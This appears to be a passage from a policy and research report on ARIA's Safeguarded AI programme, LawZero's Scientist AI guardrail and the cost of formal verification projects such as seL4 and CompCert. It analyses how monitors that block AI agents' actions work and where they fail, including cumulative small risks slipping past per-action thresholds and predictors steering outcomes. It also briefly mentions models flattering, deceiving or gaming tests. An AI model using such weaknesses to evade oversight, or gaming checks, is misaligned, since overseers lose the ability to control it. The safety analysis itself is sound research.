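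Dalrymple also hoped AI companies would train their next models on the tools, which ARIA will release as open source. A model can sometimes pass the tests for ordinary code without doing the job properly, but cheating a proof checker is much harder because the proof has to cover every case. The better-trained models would then make ARIA's tools more useful. This plan would let a small public agency get help from companies with far larger budgets, but it works only while those companies keep training new models.

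ARIA then cancelled the £8.4 million round for products in physical industries, but let the nine pilot teams finish and considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well. ARIA explains on the programme's web page that frontier AI had advanced faster than it had projected. The original plan allowed for the possibility that companies would not make the most dangerous general models openly available, and that a secure gatekeeper would then offer customers a safer way to use them. ARIA concluded that this hypothesis had proved false.

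Around the same time, Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, took over as director. ARIA said the change did not affect the contracts, funding or objectives of the tooling teams. Kathleen Fisher, who had led the HACMS programme, succeeded Gur as ARIA's chief executive.

### Ammann's revised aims

Ammann's thesis of May 2026 keeps most of the mathematics but changes its purpose. The original strategy, which included Dalrymple's 15-year deadline, was to use a profitable demonstration to persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only inside a gatekeeper. Ammann thinks a timely international consensus on such a gatekeeper has become less likely, and says ARIA will therefore focus on making society harder to attack.

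The thesis gives no probability for that judgement and doesn't discuss a halt. Governments might agree to stop training larger models even if they can't agree on how to use the existing ones. But some advocates hope the rules for ending a halt would include something like a gatekeeper. The programme, which invented that term, no longer counts on enough countries accepting one in time.

Ammann also chose cybersecurity as the first field of application, and verified software became the programme's main demonstration less than two years after ARIA had decided not to focus on it. In August 2024 ARIA had called verified software "highly suitable" for a simple version of the gatekeeper, but left it out because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible.

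ARIA had good reasons for the change. AI models had started finding serious flaws in well-defended software, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Dalrymple had already argued in the November interview that shorter timelines made an early impact more important, and that feedback is much faster in information technology than elsewhere. But ARIA also replaced a demonstration it had considered difficult with one it had considered already within reach.

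### The 2025 milestones

In its two machine-learning calls, ARIA gave applicants five delivery dates for the rest of the programme.

| Due | Milestone | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation approves the requirements for the software and interfaces | ARIA never set up the organisation, but had committed all the tooling money by this date |
| July 2026 | ARIA picks 2–4 application areas for full products | Cancelled, with a cybersecurity call in its place |
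| September 2026 | The theorists hand over the full specification of the languages | Unclear; ARIA's project list that month still called it an intended output |
| August or September 2027 | The software is complete and the machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance | Not yet due, and now without that organisation |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or real pilots | Not yet due; verified security software should arrive by the end of November 2027 instead |

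The original timetable was already tight. The software teams had to settle their first requirements four months before they received the languages the software would implement. They would finish the software only three or four months before the application teams had to deliver. The application teams would have had prototypes earlier, but if the theory work had run six months late, the pilots would probably have missed the end of the programme.

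The September 2026 handover would be the most informative milestone, because ARIA has always treated the theory as the foundation. Public evidence on whether it happened is weak. ARIA's project list described the document in the future tense in September, but the wording was the same as in June, so perhaps nobody had updated the page. In May, Ammann still presented defining the languages as a goal of the programme.

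The programme is still due to finish at the end of 2027, but most of what ARIA originally promised for that date is no longer in the plan, so it would be misleading to call the programme on schedule. Calling it late would be unfair, though, because ARIA cancelled two of the milestones on purpose and had a plausible reason.

The pilot teams kept their funding, and Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices among the fields to enter as the tools improve. It would therefore go too far to say that ARIA dropped the hard part to avoid being seen to miss the deadline. But Ammann leaves open whether ARIA will hold another applications call in 2027. If it does, the winners will have less than a year before the programme ends, compared with about 17 months for the product teams under the original plan.

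The record provides very little evidence of how long a certified grid controller takes to build. ARIA once planned to have one, or something like it, within about three and a half years of starting. That figure comes from a cancelled funding round and nobody has tested it, so it is a weak basis for planning a halt.

### Eight cybersecurity projects

In May 2026, ARIA offered £20 million in a cybersecurity funding call. It expected to give three to six teams about £2.5–3.5 million each to build important security software and prove its key properties. A separate team would receive £2–3 million to attack the results. By November, ARIA was backing eight projects with £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each.

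The teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component. The attackers, who can watch the whole process, then have a week to break it. In the last week, the builders study the attackers' report and choose the next target. Each target can be more ambitious than the last, so ARIA can adjust its goals to improvements in AI every two months instead of setting them two years ahead as it did in 2025.

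One of ARIA's example targets is SSH, the system that administrators use to log in to servers over the internet. The smallest useful version would verify the code that reads incoming messages, sets up the encrypted connection and checks who is logging in. The proof would have to hold whatever bytes a stranger sends to the server. A more ambitious version would add the code for running several sessions over one connection, and the stretch goal is a complete server that could replace existing ones without changes elsewhere.

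This is valuable work, but it avoids much of the problem of modelling the world. The specification for an SSH server describes messages and permissions, and the server either follows it or doesn't. Verifying it doesn't require a model of the weather or electric cars, as verifying control of a power grid would. ARIA itself said in 2024 that in verified software the world model is implicit in the specification. So even a complete success by November 2027 would be little help in estimating how long it takes to model a power grid, let alone a whole society.

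It would also cover only part of cybersecurity. ARIA excludes attacks that trick people, exploit badly configured systems, corrupt the supply chain or use physical side effects of a computer's operation. It estimates that the remaining attacks, which proofs could in principle rule out, account for more than a trillion pounds a year, or 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

There are few results so far. If the first teams began on 1 September, as ARIA intended, they finished their first cycle at the end of October and were in the middle of their second in early December. The programme page describes the aims of the eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices, but it includes no finished component or attackers' report. More teams may join through another round, which had a cut-off of 31 October 2026 according to Innovate UK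 Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*, and ARIA was still inviting applications on its funding page on 3 December.

The published sums add up to about £10 million more than the £59 million total that ARIA still quotes. The original tooling calls came to £23 million, and the £18 million from machine learning raises that to £41 million. Adding £1 million for the preparatory teams, £5.4 million for the pilots and £22 million for cybersecurity gives £69.4 million. Perhaps ARIA awarded less than it offered in some calls, or found more money elsewhere. The published sums therefore don't show what the tooling now costs.

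### How many people work on it

ARIA has published far more about money than about staff. The 22 theory projects have 25 named leaders. ARIA encouraged applicants to commit most of their working time, and was willing to pay for over 80% of a senior academic's time, but the project list doesn't give anyone's hours or the number of researchers in each group. The nine pilot teams could work part-time. ARIA expected a typical cybersecurity team to have two to four people, which would mean 16 to 32 people across eight projects.

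If each pilot team is counted as one person, the total is 50 to 66 people. This total combines named people with expected team sizes, and they did not all work at the same time, since several theory projects closed before the cybersecurity teams started. The preparatory machine-learning teams add at most ten people for 3.5 months, or about three person-years. The largest gap in the count is in tooling, which has most of the money. ARIA planned for three to six software teams and two to six teams on social and political questions, but didn't specify in its calls how many people each should have.

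The budget gives a rough upper limit on the number of staff. If a person-year costs £150,000, including overheads, £59 million buys about 390 person-years, or roughly 110 people for the programme's three and a half years. At £250,000, it buys about 240 person-years, or just under 70 people. Both prices are assumptions, and both results are too high if much of the money goes on computing. That may well be the case in cybersecurity, where ARIA expects teams to budget up to £200,000 per cycle for computing on average. Seven cycles at that rate would cost £1.4 million, about half of an average award.

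Individual grants don't settle the question either. The University of Oxford received more than £1 million for three of the theory projects. An even split of the first £3.5 million among all 22 projects would have been about £160,000 each. Some projects may therefore have paid for several researchers and others for little more than one person's time.

These counts exclude the employees of frontier AI companies whose work replaced the £18 million team. ARIA pays for a small part of that work through its computing bills. The counts also exclude the industry staff who answered the pilot teams' questions. A country repeating the programme without access to commercial models would need many more people than ARIA has funded, but ARIA has published nothing that shows how many.

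## Figures from other organisations working on provable or non-agentic AI

LawZero is a non-profit in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, founded in June 2025 to build a system he calls Scientist AI. In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero, or about £160 million at C$1.85 to the pound. That is nearly three times the £59 million for ARIA's programme.

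Bengio wants Scientist AI to be non-agentic. It would predict what will happen, but it would have no goals and would not choose its answers to influence events. Its first job would be to monitor other companies' AI agents and block actions that look too dangerous. ARIA's gatekeeper has a similar role, but Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm instead of proving a limit on it. Scientist AI would learn about the world from data, so nobody would have to write and review a formal world model line by line. That could save thousands of person-years, but the guarantee would be weaker.

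### How Scientist AI would estimate harm

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. Ordinary language models learn by imitating text, and the researchers worry that this gives them human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward the models for answers people like, which can teach them to flatter or deceive.

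To avoid the imitation, LawZero would rewrite the data before training on it. Suppose an engineer's report says that a transformer on the electricity grid is in good condition. The rewritten data would record only that the engineer wrote this on a certain date. The statement that the transformer is in good condition would be separate, and the system would have to estimate its probability. Direct measurements, program results and proven statements would count as facts, and almost everything else as somebody's claim. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation. They specify what it must achieve but don't yet have a finished algorithm for it.

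The core of the system is a neural network called the Predictor. For any statement y and context x, it returns a number Q(y | x) that should come close to

P(y | x, D),

the probability a perfect Bayesian reasoner would give y after seeing the whole dataset D. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest intermediate statements, such as "the transformer's oil is overheating". The Predictor judges how probable each of these is and combines the results, which also gives people a line of reasoning to inspect.

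Separate, ordinary code decides what to do with the predictions. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes installing a software patch. The code asks the Predictor how likely a specified harm H is if the action goes ahead, and how likely it is otherwise. It then compares the two on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)):

Δ = log-odds of H with the action − log-odds of H without it.

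If Δ reaches a threshold α, the code blocks the action. For example, if the patch would raise the probability of a serious failure from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, Δ is about 2.3, and a guardrail with α = 1 would block the patch.

A drawback of the log-odds scale is that, with the same α = 1, an action that raises the probability of harm from 20% to 40% scores 0.98 and goes ahead. The designers can choose a much smaller α, but Δ still measures a relative change. The grid specification in Dalrymple's thesis instead caps the added harm at a fixed 1 in 10,000. A guardrail for dangerous systems would probably need both a relative and a fixed limit.

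The comparison also assumes that blocking is the cautious choice. That is reasonable for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but not for a grid controller. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis and a conservative default action, so the backup controller that guaranteed-safe AI requires would still be necessary.

### Why accuracy alone isn't enough

A system that only makes accurate predictions can still steer events if people act on what it predicts. Bengio and colleagues show this with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up is whatever the Predictor announces, as long as the announcement lies between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in that range is correct. The Predictor could therefore steer the number towards 5 by announcing 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

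LawZero addresses this by making the training "consequence-invariant", which means the developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after it answers. In the example, up and down are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them alike. If it announces 75% at −3, it must announce 25% at +3. It therefore can't steer towards 5, which requires announcing 75% at both places. The paper concedes that the Predictor could still steer towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The real world has fewer neat symmetries than a number line, and how much protection remains there is an open question.

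The rule is also a commercial disadvantage, because a competitor without it could improve its product faster. Software companies normally release a product, measure how well it works and keep the version that does best. LawZero could not choose between versions of the Predictor this way, because that would select for consequences. It could add what it observed to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

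### What the theorem proves

The main theorem concerns the risk that training accidentally produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit over the whole period of use.

Imagine every possible Predictor, sorted into groups by how far its answers are from those of the perfect Bayesian reasoner. Before training, when the network's settings are random, some fraction of each group is dangerous. Let R be the largest such fraction in any group, and let C be the most that training can multiply the fraction within a group. Then, at every stage of training,

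P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If at most one Predictor in a trillion were dangerous at the start and training could multiply that by no more than 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. The short proof is that the dangerous fraction after training is at most C × R in each group, and therefore overall.

The difficulty is showing that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require a great many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

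The paper offers the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ only to give a sense of scale, but even the scale is unreliable because errors in a neural network are often related. If the Predictor wrongly learned that a certain kind of advice is harmless, that one mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, and the fraction would be nearer 1%. The paper's appendix allows for a similar possibility, noting that dangerous Predictors can be far less rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective hardly penalises. Nobody has established how common that is.

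The argument that C is small rests on consequence-invariance. Training has no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by coincidence. This is plausible, and researchers could look for evidence against it by training many Predictors, grouping them by accuracy and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because the search might have missed them.

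### How this differs from a formal proof

A proof certificate covers one particular controller, whereas LawZero's theorem gives a probability that the training process goes wrong and provides no certificate for the trained Predictor. An inspector from a rival country would therefore have to trust the training records and the estimates of C and R. This would make it harder for rival governments to check each other's systems than with proof certificates.

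Human experts can read and argue about a formal world model, but in Scientist AI the model is spread through a neural network, and people see only the statements that the Explainer puts into words. LawZero's theorem also measures danger by the beliefs of the perfect Bayesian reasoner, not by what is true. If the data don't reveal a hazard, such as the non-compliant protection settings in the Spanish blackout, even a perfect Predictor will miss it.

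The safety argument also assumes that the guardrail would be good enough if the Predictor were perfect. But the guardrail checks one action at a time, and small risks add up. If each of 100 actions raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, a guardrail with α = 0.1 would let them all through. Together they could raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 150. Bengio and colleagues suggest a risk budget for the whole period of use, but leave the details to future work.

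LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of AI agents built on top of the Predictor, and the paper leaves open what happens when several Predictors interact. Society-wide defence would have to deal with all of these.

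The two approaches could still work together. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as one layer that anticipates risks, with independent verification and operational controls around it. A Predictor might also help people who write formal world models by pointing out where a model is probably wrong. Bengio and colleagues thank ARIA as one of their funders.

### LawZero's money and staff

LawZero began with US$30 million and 15 staff. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, which would have been until the end of 2026. That implies spending about US$20 million a year, or US$1.3 million for each of the first 15 employees. Salaries alone would hardly cost that much, so the plan must have included rapid hiring, a lot of computing, or both. A grant from the Gates Foundation later helped bring LawZero's total funding above US$35 million, according to The Logic's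 *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

The plans then grew quickly. In February 2026 LawZero was starting a campaign to expand to more than 200 staff, and Canada's AI minister said the government had signed a letter of intent to support it (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named research of this kind as a possible area for the two countries to cooperate on. By July LawZero had roughly 40 staff. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, could see it reaching 100 within a year and well over 300 in the years after that (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*).

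If LawZero's staff grew steadily from 15 to 40 between June 2025 and July 2026, they did about 30 person-years of work in that time, not counting the years of academic research that Bengio drew on. That is a small amount for such a large aim, and it produced a theoretical case rather than a finished system.

The Canadian and German money would pay for an office in Berlin, a larger research team and dedicated computing in Canada through two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). The article says LawZero has "secured" C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) describes the commitment as "up to" that amount. The chip company NVIDIA had already donated computing resources in July. LawZero (2026) gave no value for them, so a total budget that includes computing cannot be calculated.

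How long C$300 million would last depends mostly on how much is spent on computing. Assuming that half is, and that a person-year costs C$300,000, the other half would buy 500 person-years, enough for 100 people for five years or 300 people for 20 months. Ramadori's larger team would therefore soon need more money, unless LawZero could sell something by then.

### What LawZero expects to finish, and when

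LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026. The article says the organisation aims to show that "for the first time, AI can be put under human control". A working guardrail would show much less than that. It would be a demonstration in the sense used for ARIA's programme, and it could be useful while still falling far short of a defence against AI systems whose owners refuse to install it.

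LawZero has not yet decided what its product will be. Its immediate aim is a guardrail tool that other companies could attach to their existing models. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, told Patriquin that "maybe" LawZero would eventually have an entirely new model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude. That would take much more work, because a competing model has to write the code or run the experiment itself, while a guardrail can rely on somebody else's model to do so. LawZero would also need a safety case for an agent, which the present theorem doesn't provide.

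For the whole project, Bengio estimates that a technical solution can be found "in a reasonable number of years". He told Fortune (2026) that he was increasingly confident of this, and hoped the solution would come before AI systems became powerful enough for their misalignment to cause terrible problems. His estimate is therefore partly a deadline, like the 15 years in Dalrymple's thesis, and can't be converted into a length for a halt. On its research page, LawZero describes a "multi-step pathway to safe advanced AI" but gives no date, budget or headcount for any step.

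A halt could help LawZero because the largest companies would stop training stronger models that its guardrail has to keep up with. A guardrail must foresee the consequences of an AI's proposed actions about as well as that AI can, and keeping up is expensive while models are still improving. But Scientist AI is also supposed to become a highly capable general system. An agreement that stopped all training of such systems would stop LawZero's too, unless the negotiators wrote an exception for non-agentic AI and inspectors had some way to tell that a model qualified. Consequence-invariance would be a poor test for this, since Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to certify from a system's behaviour.

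| LawZero's target | Date | Money | Staff | Estimate of the total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working products, starting with a guardrail | 2027 | US$35m raised by the time of the Gates grant; up to C$300m committed in September 2026, for all of LawZero's work | About 40 in July 2026; 100 hoped for by mid-2027 | No separate estimate on its research page or in its safety case |
| A new model to compete with commercial ones | None given; only a possibility | No separate figure | No separate figure | No estimate on its research page or in its safety case |
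| Safe advanced AI | "A reasonable number of years" | No total on its research page | Well over 300 "in the years to come" | No total in person-years or money on its research page or in its safety case |

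## What formal proofs and models have cost in human work, and how much AI now saves

Neither ARIA nor LawZero has published an estimate of how many person-years its aims would take. But several finished projects kept good records of how much work machine-checked proofs took when people had to write them. The best documented is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that an Australian team proved correct in 2009.

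### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system and decides, for instance, which program can use which part of the computer's memory. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel designed to be as small as possible. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, says it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The original proof covered 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or the other 1,200 lines of C, which start the machine.

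The team wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel should do, a detailed specification of how it should do it, and the C code. They then used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows. A separate proof showed that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does. Most properties proved about the abstract specification therefore also hold for the code.

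The team's records divide the work roughly like this:

| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Writing the two specifications | 0.6 |
| Proving that the detailed specification follows the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code follows the detailed specification | 3 |
| Building general proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Total | About 23 |

The whole project cost about $3 million, at the team's figure of $362 per line of code. The team estimated that a similar new kernel would take only 8 person-years, including design, because the tools now existed.

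Other published figures for seL4 differ a lot. Gernot Heiser, who helped create seL4, complains in his microkerneldude blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that researchers keep quoting 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The 20 person-years include work on reusable tools, and the 200,000 lines include some that a program generated. Without the tools and generated lines, the proof took 11 person-years and 165,000 handwritten lines. By 2017 the seL4 proofs had grown to a total of more than 600,000 lines, because the team had added security properties and support for more hardware.

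Those additions took fairly little work. Proving that programs can't change data without permission took about seven months, because the team could work with the abstract specification instead of the code. They thought working with the code would have taken at least ten times as long. All the security proofs together took about 4 person-years, and checking that the compiled program matches the C code took another 2.

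The proofs still assume that the hardware works. They also don't model time, so they can't rule out an attacker learning secrets by measuring how long kernel operations take.

The specifications took more work than the half a person-year or so recorded for writing them. During the first proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the detailed one. About half of these changes corrected mistakes in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. Much of the effort recorded as proof therefore also went into working out what the kernel should do.

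### A compiler and a helicopter

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Leroy reports in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that the whole development took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. Of those lines, 76% are the correctness proof, 14% are the compiler's algorithms, and 10% are the definitions of the languages.

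Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, suggest two reasons why CompCert needed so much less work than seL4. First, a compiler's correctness is easy to state, since the translated program must behave as the original would. Second, a compiler works in separate passes, so Leroy could prove each pass correct on its own. In a microkernel, almost every part can affect every other part.

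Leroy also avoided one of the hardest proofs, that of the usual method for choosing which values to keep in the processor's few fast registers. CompCert uses ordinary, unproved code to make the choice, and a small proved program then checks the result. Guaranteed-safe AI would use the same approach for its certificates, on a much larger scale.

The first version of CompCert's proof did not cover the parser, assembler or linker, and it assumed that a mathematical description of the processor was correct. Other researchers later spent about six processor-years testing CompCert on millions of random programs. They found bugs in the unproved front end and in the processor description, but none in the proved middle, where every other compiler they tested had bugs. Even a small world model, of a processor with a published manual, contained errors that the proof could not catch.

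HACMS, the American military research programme that Dalrymple cites, tried to protect whole vehicles over three 18-month phases. In the first 16 months, one group of teams rebuilt most of the software of a small quadcopter, producing about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. That is about nine times as much as seL4, but the researchers proved far less about it. They showed that the code has no memory errors, that the quadcopter ignores messages without valid credentials, and that every valid message it receives eventually reaches the motors. Much of the code was in Ivory, a new language that prevents memory errors by design, so nobody had to write a proof for each line.

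Professional hackers had six weeks and all the source code, but could not break in remotely. In the second phase, the researchers gave them full control of the part of the onboard computer that ran ordinary Linux. The hackers destroyed the camera software there but could not disturb the flight, because seL4 kept that part separate from the flight software. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, passed similar tests.

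| Project | Code | Proof | Recorded effort | Main things not proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 165,000 handwritten lines | 11 person-years for the proof, 9 for tools | Hardware, assembly and start-up code, timing |
| CompCert | About 5,900 lines | About 32,000 lines | 3 person-years | Parser, assembler, linker, accuracy of the processor model |
| HACMS quadcopter, first phase | About 80,000 lines | Selected properties only | 16 months' work by several teams | Most of the code's intended behaviour, hardware, physical attacks |

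HACMS also built something close to the backup controller that guaranteed-safe AI requires. A small verified program overrides the rest of the software if the helicopter is about to leave a permitted area. This is encouraging, although a rule against leaving an area is much easier to specify than a rule against causing a blackout.

Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 study that put the number of formal methods experts at under 5,000 worldwide. If a halt began without capable AI, many more people would need training.

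### How the work grows with the specification

People often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. Heiser considers this ratio meaningless because the proof gets longer as the specification becomes more complete, even if the code is correct and never changes. His example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification asks only for a list of the right length in increasing order, a program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input would rule that program out, but would still allow one that turns [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. A complete specification also has to say that each number occurs equally often in the input and the output.

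The size of the specification is a better guide to the work. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) combines three studies, mostly of seL4. One found that code length grew in proportion to specification length. Another, *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014), found that working time grew in proportion to proof length. The third found that proof length grew with the square of the size of the statement being proved, measured by the number of different definitions in it. Together, they suggest that doubling the size of a specification roughly quadruples the work of the proof.

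The evidence for the square law is moderate. The three studies measured slightly different things, and it fitted well only after the researchers excluded definitions that a proof never uses. Other researchers examined about 200 collections of Isabelle proofs and found a good fit in only about 50, with software proofs fitting best.

Modularity can save a great deal of this work. If a specification of size S takes cS² of effort, then k independent parts of equal size take

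k × c(S/k)² = cS²/k.

seL4's specification had about 4,900 lines, and its proof took 11 person-years. By the square law, a specification ten times as long would take about 1,100 person-years, or 110 if engineers could divide it into ten independent parts. They would also have to prove that the parts work together. An AI that made proofs 100 times faster would reduce the 1,100 person-years to 11. So if nobody can divide the specification, a hundredfold gain in speed allows only a tenfold increase in its length. This is a rough extrapolation from one kernel, and nobody has shown that the square law applies to proofs written by AI.

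An electricity grid should be easier than a microkernel to divide into parts that can be proved separately, since a substation affects distant ones only through the lines between them. But the largest failures spread through those lines, as rising voltage did in Spain, so the proof that the parts work together may be the most important one.

Keeping a proof up to date also takes work. Klein and colleagues report that during the original seL4 project, one change to less than 5% of the code forced the team to redo 17% of the proof. Other changes had much smaller effects. A small improvement that took a day to program typically took two or three days to verify.

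Even before AI, better programming languages had reduced the work needed for formal proofs. Klein and colleagues designed Cogent, a language whose compiler automatically proves that the C code it generates matches the original program. With Cogent, verifying two operations of a file system took about 0.7 person-months per 100 lines, compared with 1.65 for seL4. The file-system proof was only partial, so they claim a more cautious saving of a third to a half.

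### Cyc and the cost of a world model

None of these projects had to describe much of the world outside a computer. The closest large example of such a description is Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that Doug Lenat and colleagues began in 1984. Lenat hoped that a computer could reason sensibly if people first wrote down what everybody knows, such as the fact that a person can't be in two places at once.

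In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) estimated that the project had taken 100 person-years so far and produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms. That is 10,000 axioms per person-year, or about one every 11 minutes at 1,800 working hours a year. By 2017, Cyc had about 24.5 million rules and assertions and had taken well over 1,000 person-years. Spending an hour on each of the 2 million papers in the open agency proposal would take about as long.

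Cyc resembles a world model for guaranteed-safe AI because people can read it. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) emphasise that Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of each piece of knowledge, both of which reviewers of a world model would want.

Cyc differs greatly from a grid model, though, and some of the differences make the grid model easier to build while others make it harder. Cyc covers human life in general, whereas a grid model needs only the parts that affect the grid, and engineers already have good equations for generators and lines. But many of Cyc's entries are rules of thumb. A rule that is usually right is useful for common-sense reasoning, but a safety proof would also have to account for how often it fails and what happens then. Cyc's builders could also release it with gaps, while guaranteed-safe AI requires a model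 that covers every effect relevant to the specification.

Cyc is therefore weak evidence about how much work a grid model would take, but it is more useful for estimating broader projects. Over some decades, a few hundred people wrote down millions of facts for it and still had more to add. For society-wide defence, 1,000 person-years looks more like a starting point than an upper limit, unless AI does most of the writing.

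In some fields, a world model may never support a proof about reality. Ammann suggests that for epidemics, ecosystems and economies, researchers may have to check that a model is consistent rather than correct. Such a model would still be useful to a government comparing policies, but it wouldn't give an upper limit on the probability of harm.

### What AI can already prove

In 2017 Klein and colleagues wrote that automated methods could not yet discover deep and large proofs. In April 2025 Heiser still saw almost no chance that the older kind of automatic solver, which doesn't use language models, would soon verify anything as complex as seL4. AI has since changed what people can expect from automated proof.

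*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys how well AI could specify and verify software by March 2026. VeriStruct verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, such as linked lists and hash maps. 3DGen turned the written standards for 20 network formats into formal descriptions, from which an existing tool generates code that is correct by construction. AutoVerus found correct proofs for Rust programs 3.6 times as often as GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, did on a first attempt.

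These results are useful, but they cover small, self-contained problems, and Lahiri doesn't say how many hours or how much money they took. In the larger job that Ammann cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit but produced no proof. ARIA's cybersecurity teams could provide better evidence by publishing their human hours and computing costs for direct comparison with seL4.

Pure mathematics suits automated proof better than a power grid does. The four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, is simple to state but took over a century to prove. Trustworthy Systems puts the machine-checked proof at about 60,000 lines. To trust the result, people have to check only the short statement and the definitions behind it, because a computer checks the rest. For a power grid, the world model is part of the theorem's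 statement, so if the model has a million lines, people have to trust all of them.

### Deciding what to require

Lahiri thinks the main bottleneck is now checking specifications, because only the user knows what the user wanted. Even a request to "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] could reasonably mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. An AI can prove that a program does either of these, but the proof can't establish which one the user meant.

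Experts also miss mistakes in specifications. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers rated it as strong. But a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include all the common elements.

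A requirement for a power grid could have the same kind of flaw. Engineers might require the voltage to stay within safe limits at every connected house, and a controller could meet that requirement by disconnecting all the houses. Other flaws of this kind will be harder to spot than this one.

Software found the mistake in the list example, so AI can help with checking too. The method checks whether the specification accepts examples of correct inputs and outputs, then changes the outputs to wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects. In the same evaluation, the method also found three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that contradicted themselves.

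AI can also find the most useful questions to ask a person. The system TiCoder generates several programs from one request, finds inputs for which they give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right. In a small study of 15 professional developers working with short programs, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The method worked because the developers could look at an example and know the right output, but nobody can tell just by looking how a thousand interacting heat pumps should behave.

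### If proofs become 100 times faster

Suppose proof is a share p of a project's work, and AI makes it s times faster. The project as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If proof is 70% of the work and becomes 100 times faster, the work as a whole becomes about 3.3 times faster (1 / (0.3 + 0.007)). Even instant proof would barely increase that, because the other 30% would take as long as before.

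A reasonable guess is that proof takes 70% of the work in a software project. In seL4, it took about half of all the work, or 80% if we exclude the general tools. For a grid controller, 70% is probably much too high, because there is much more modelling to do. The table therefore compares two hypothetical projects, using assumed shares of work. In the software project, proof is 70%, drafting models and specifications is 15%, and human decisions, measurement and audit are 15%. In the grid project, the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%.

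| What AI changes | Software project | Grid project |
|---|---|---|
| Proof becomes 100 times faster | 3.3 times faster | 1.2 times faster |
| Drafting also becomes 10 times faster | 5.8 times faster | 2.3 times faster |
| Decisions, measurement and audit also take half as long | 10 times faster | 4.1 times faster |
| Proof and drafting speed up as above, but decisions, measurement and audit take twice as long | 3.1 times faster | 1.2 times faster |

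For the grid project, help with drafting matters more than any further improvement in proof. But the last row shows that doubling the time for human work cancels the whole benefit of faster drafting. That could happen because engineers learn how a model works while writing it. If an AI writes the model, somebody has to learn it from the finished text.

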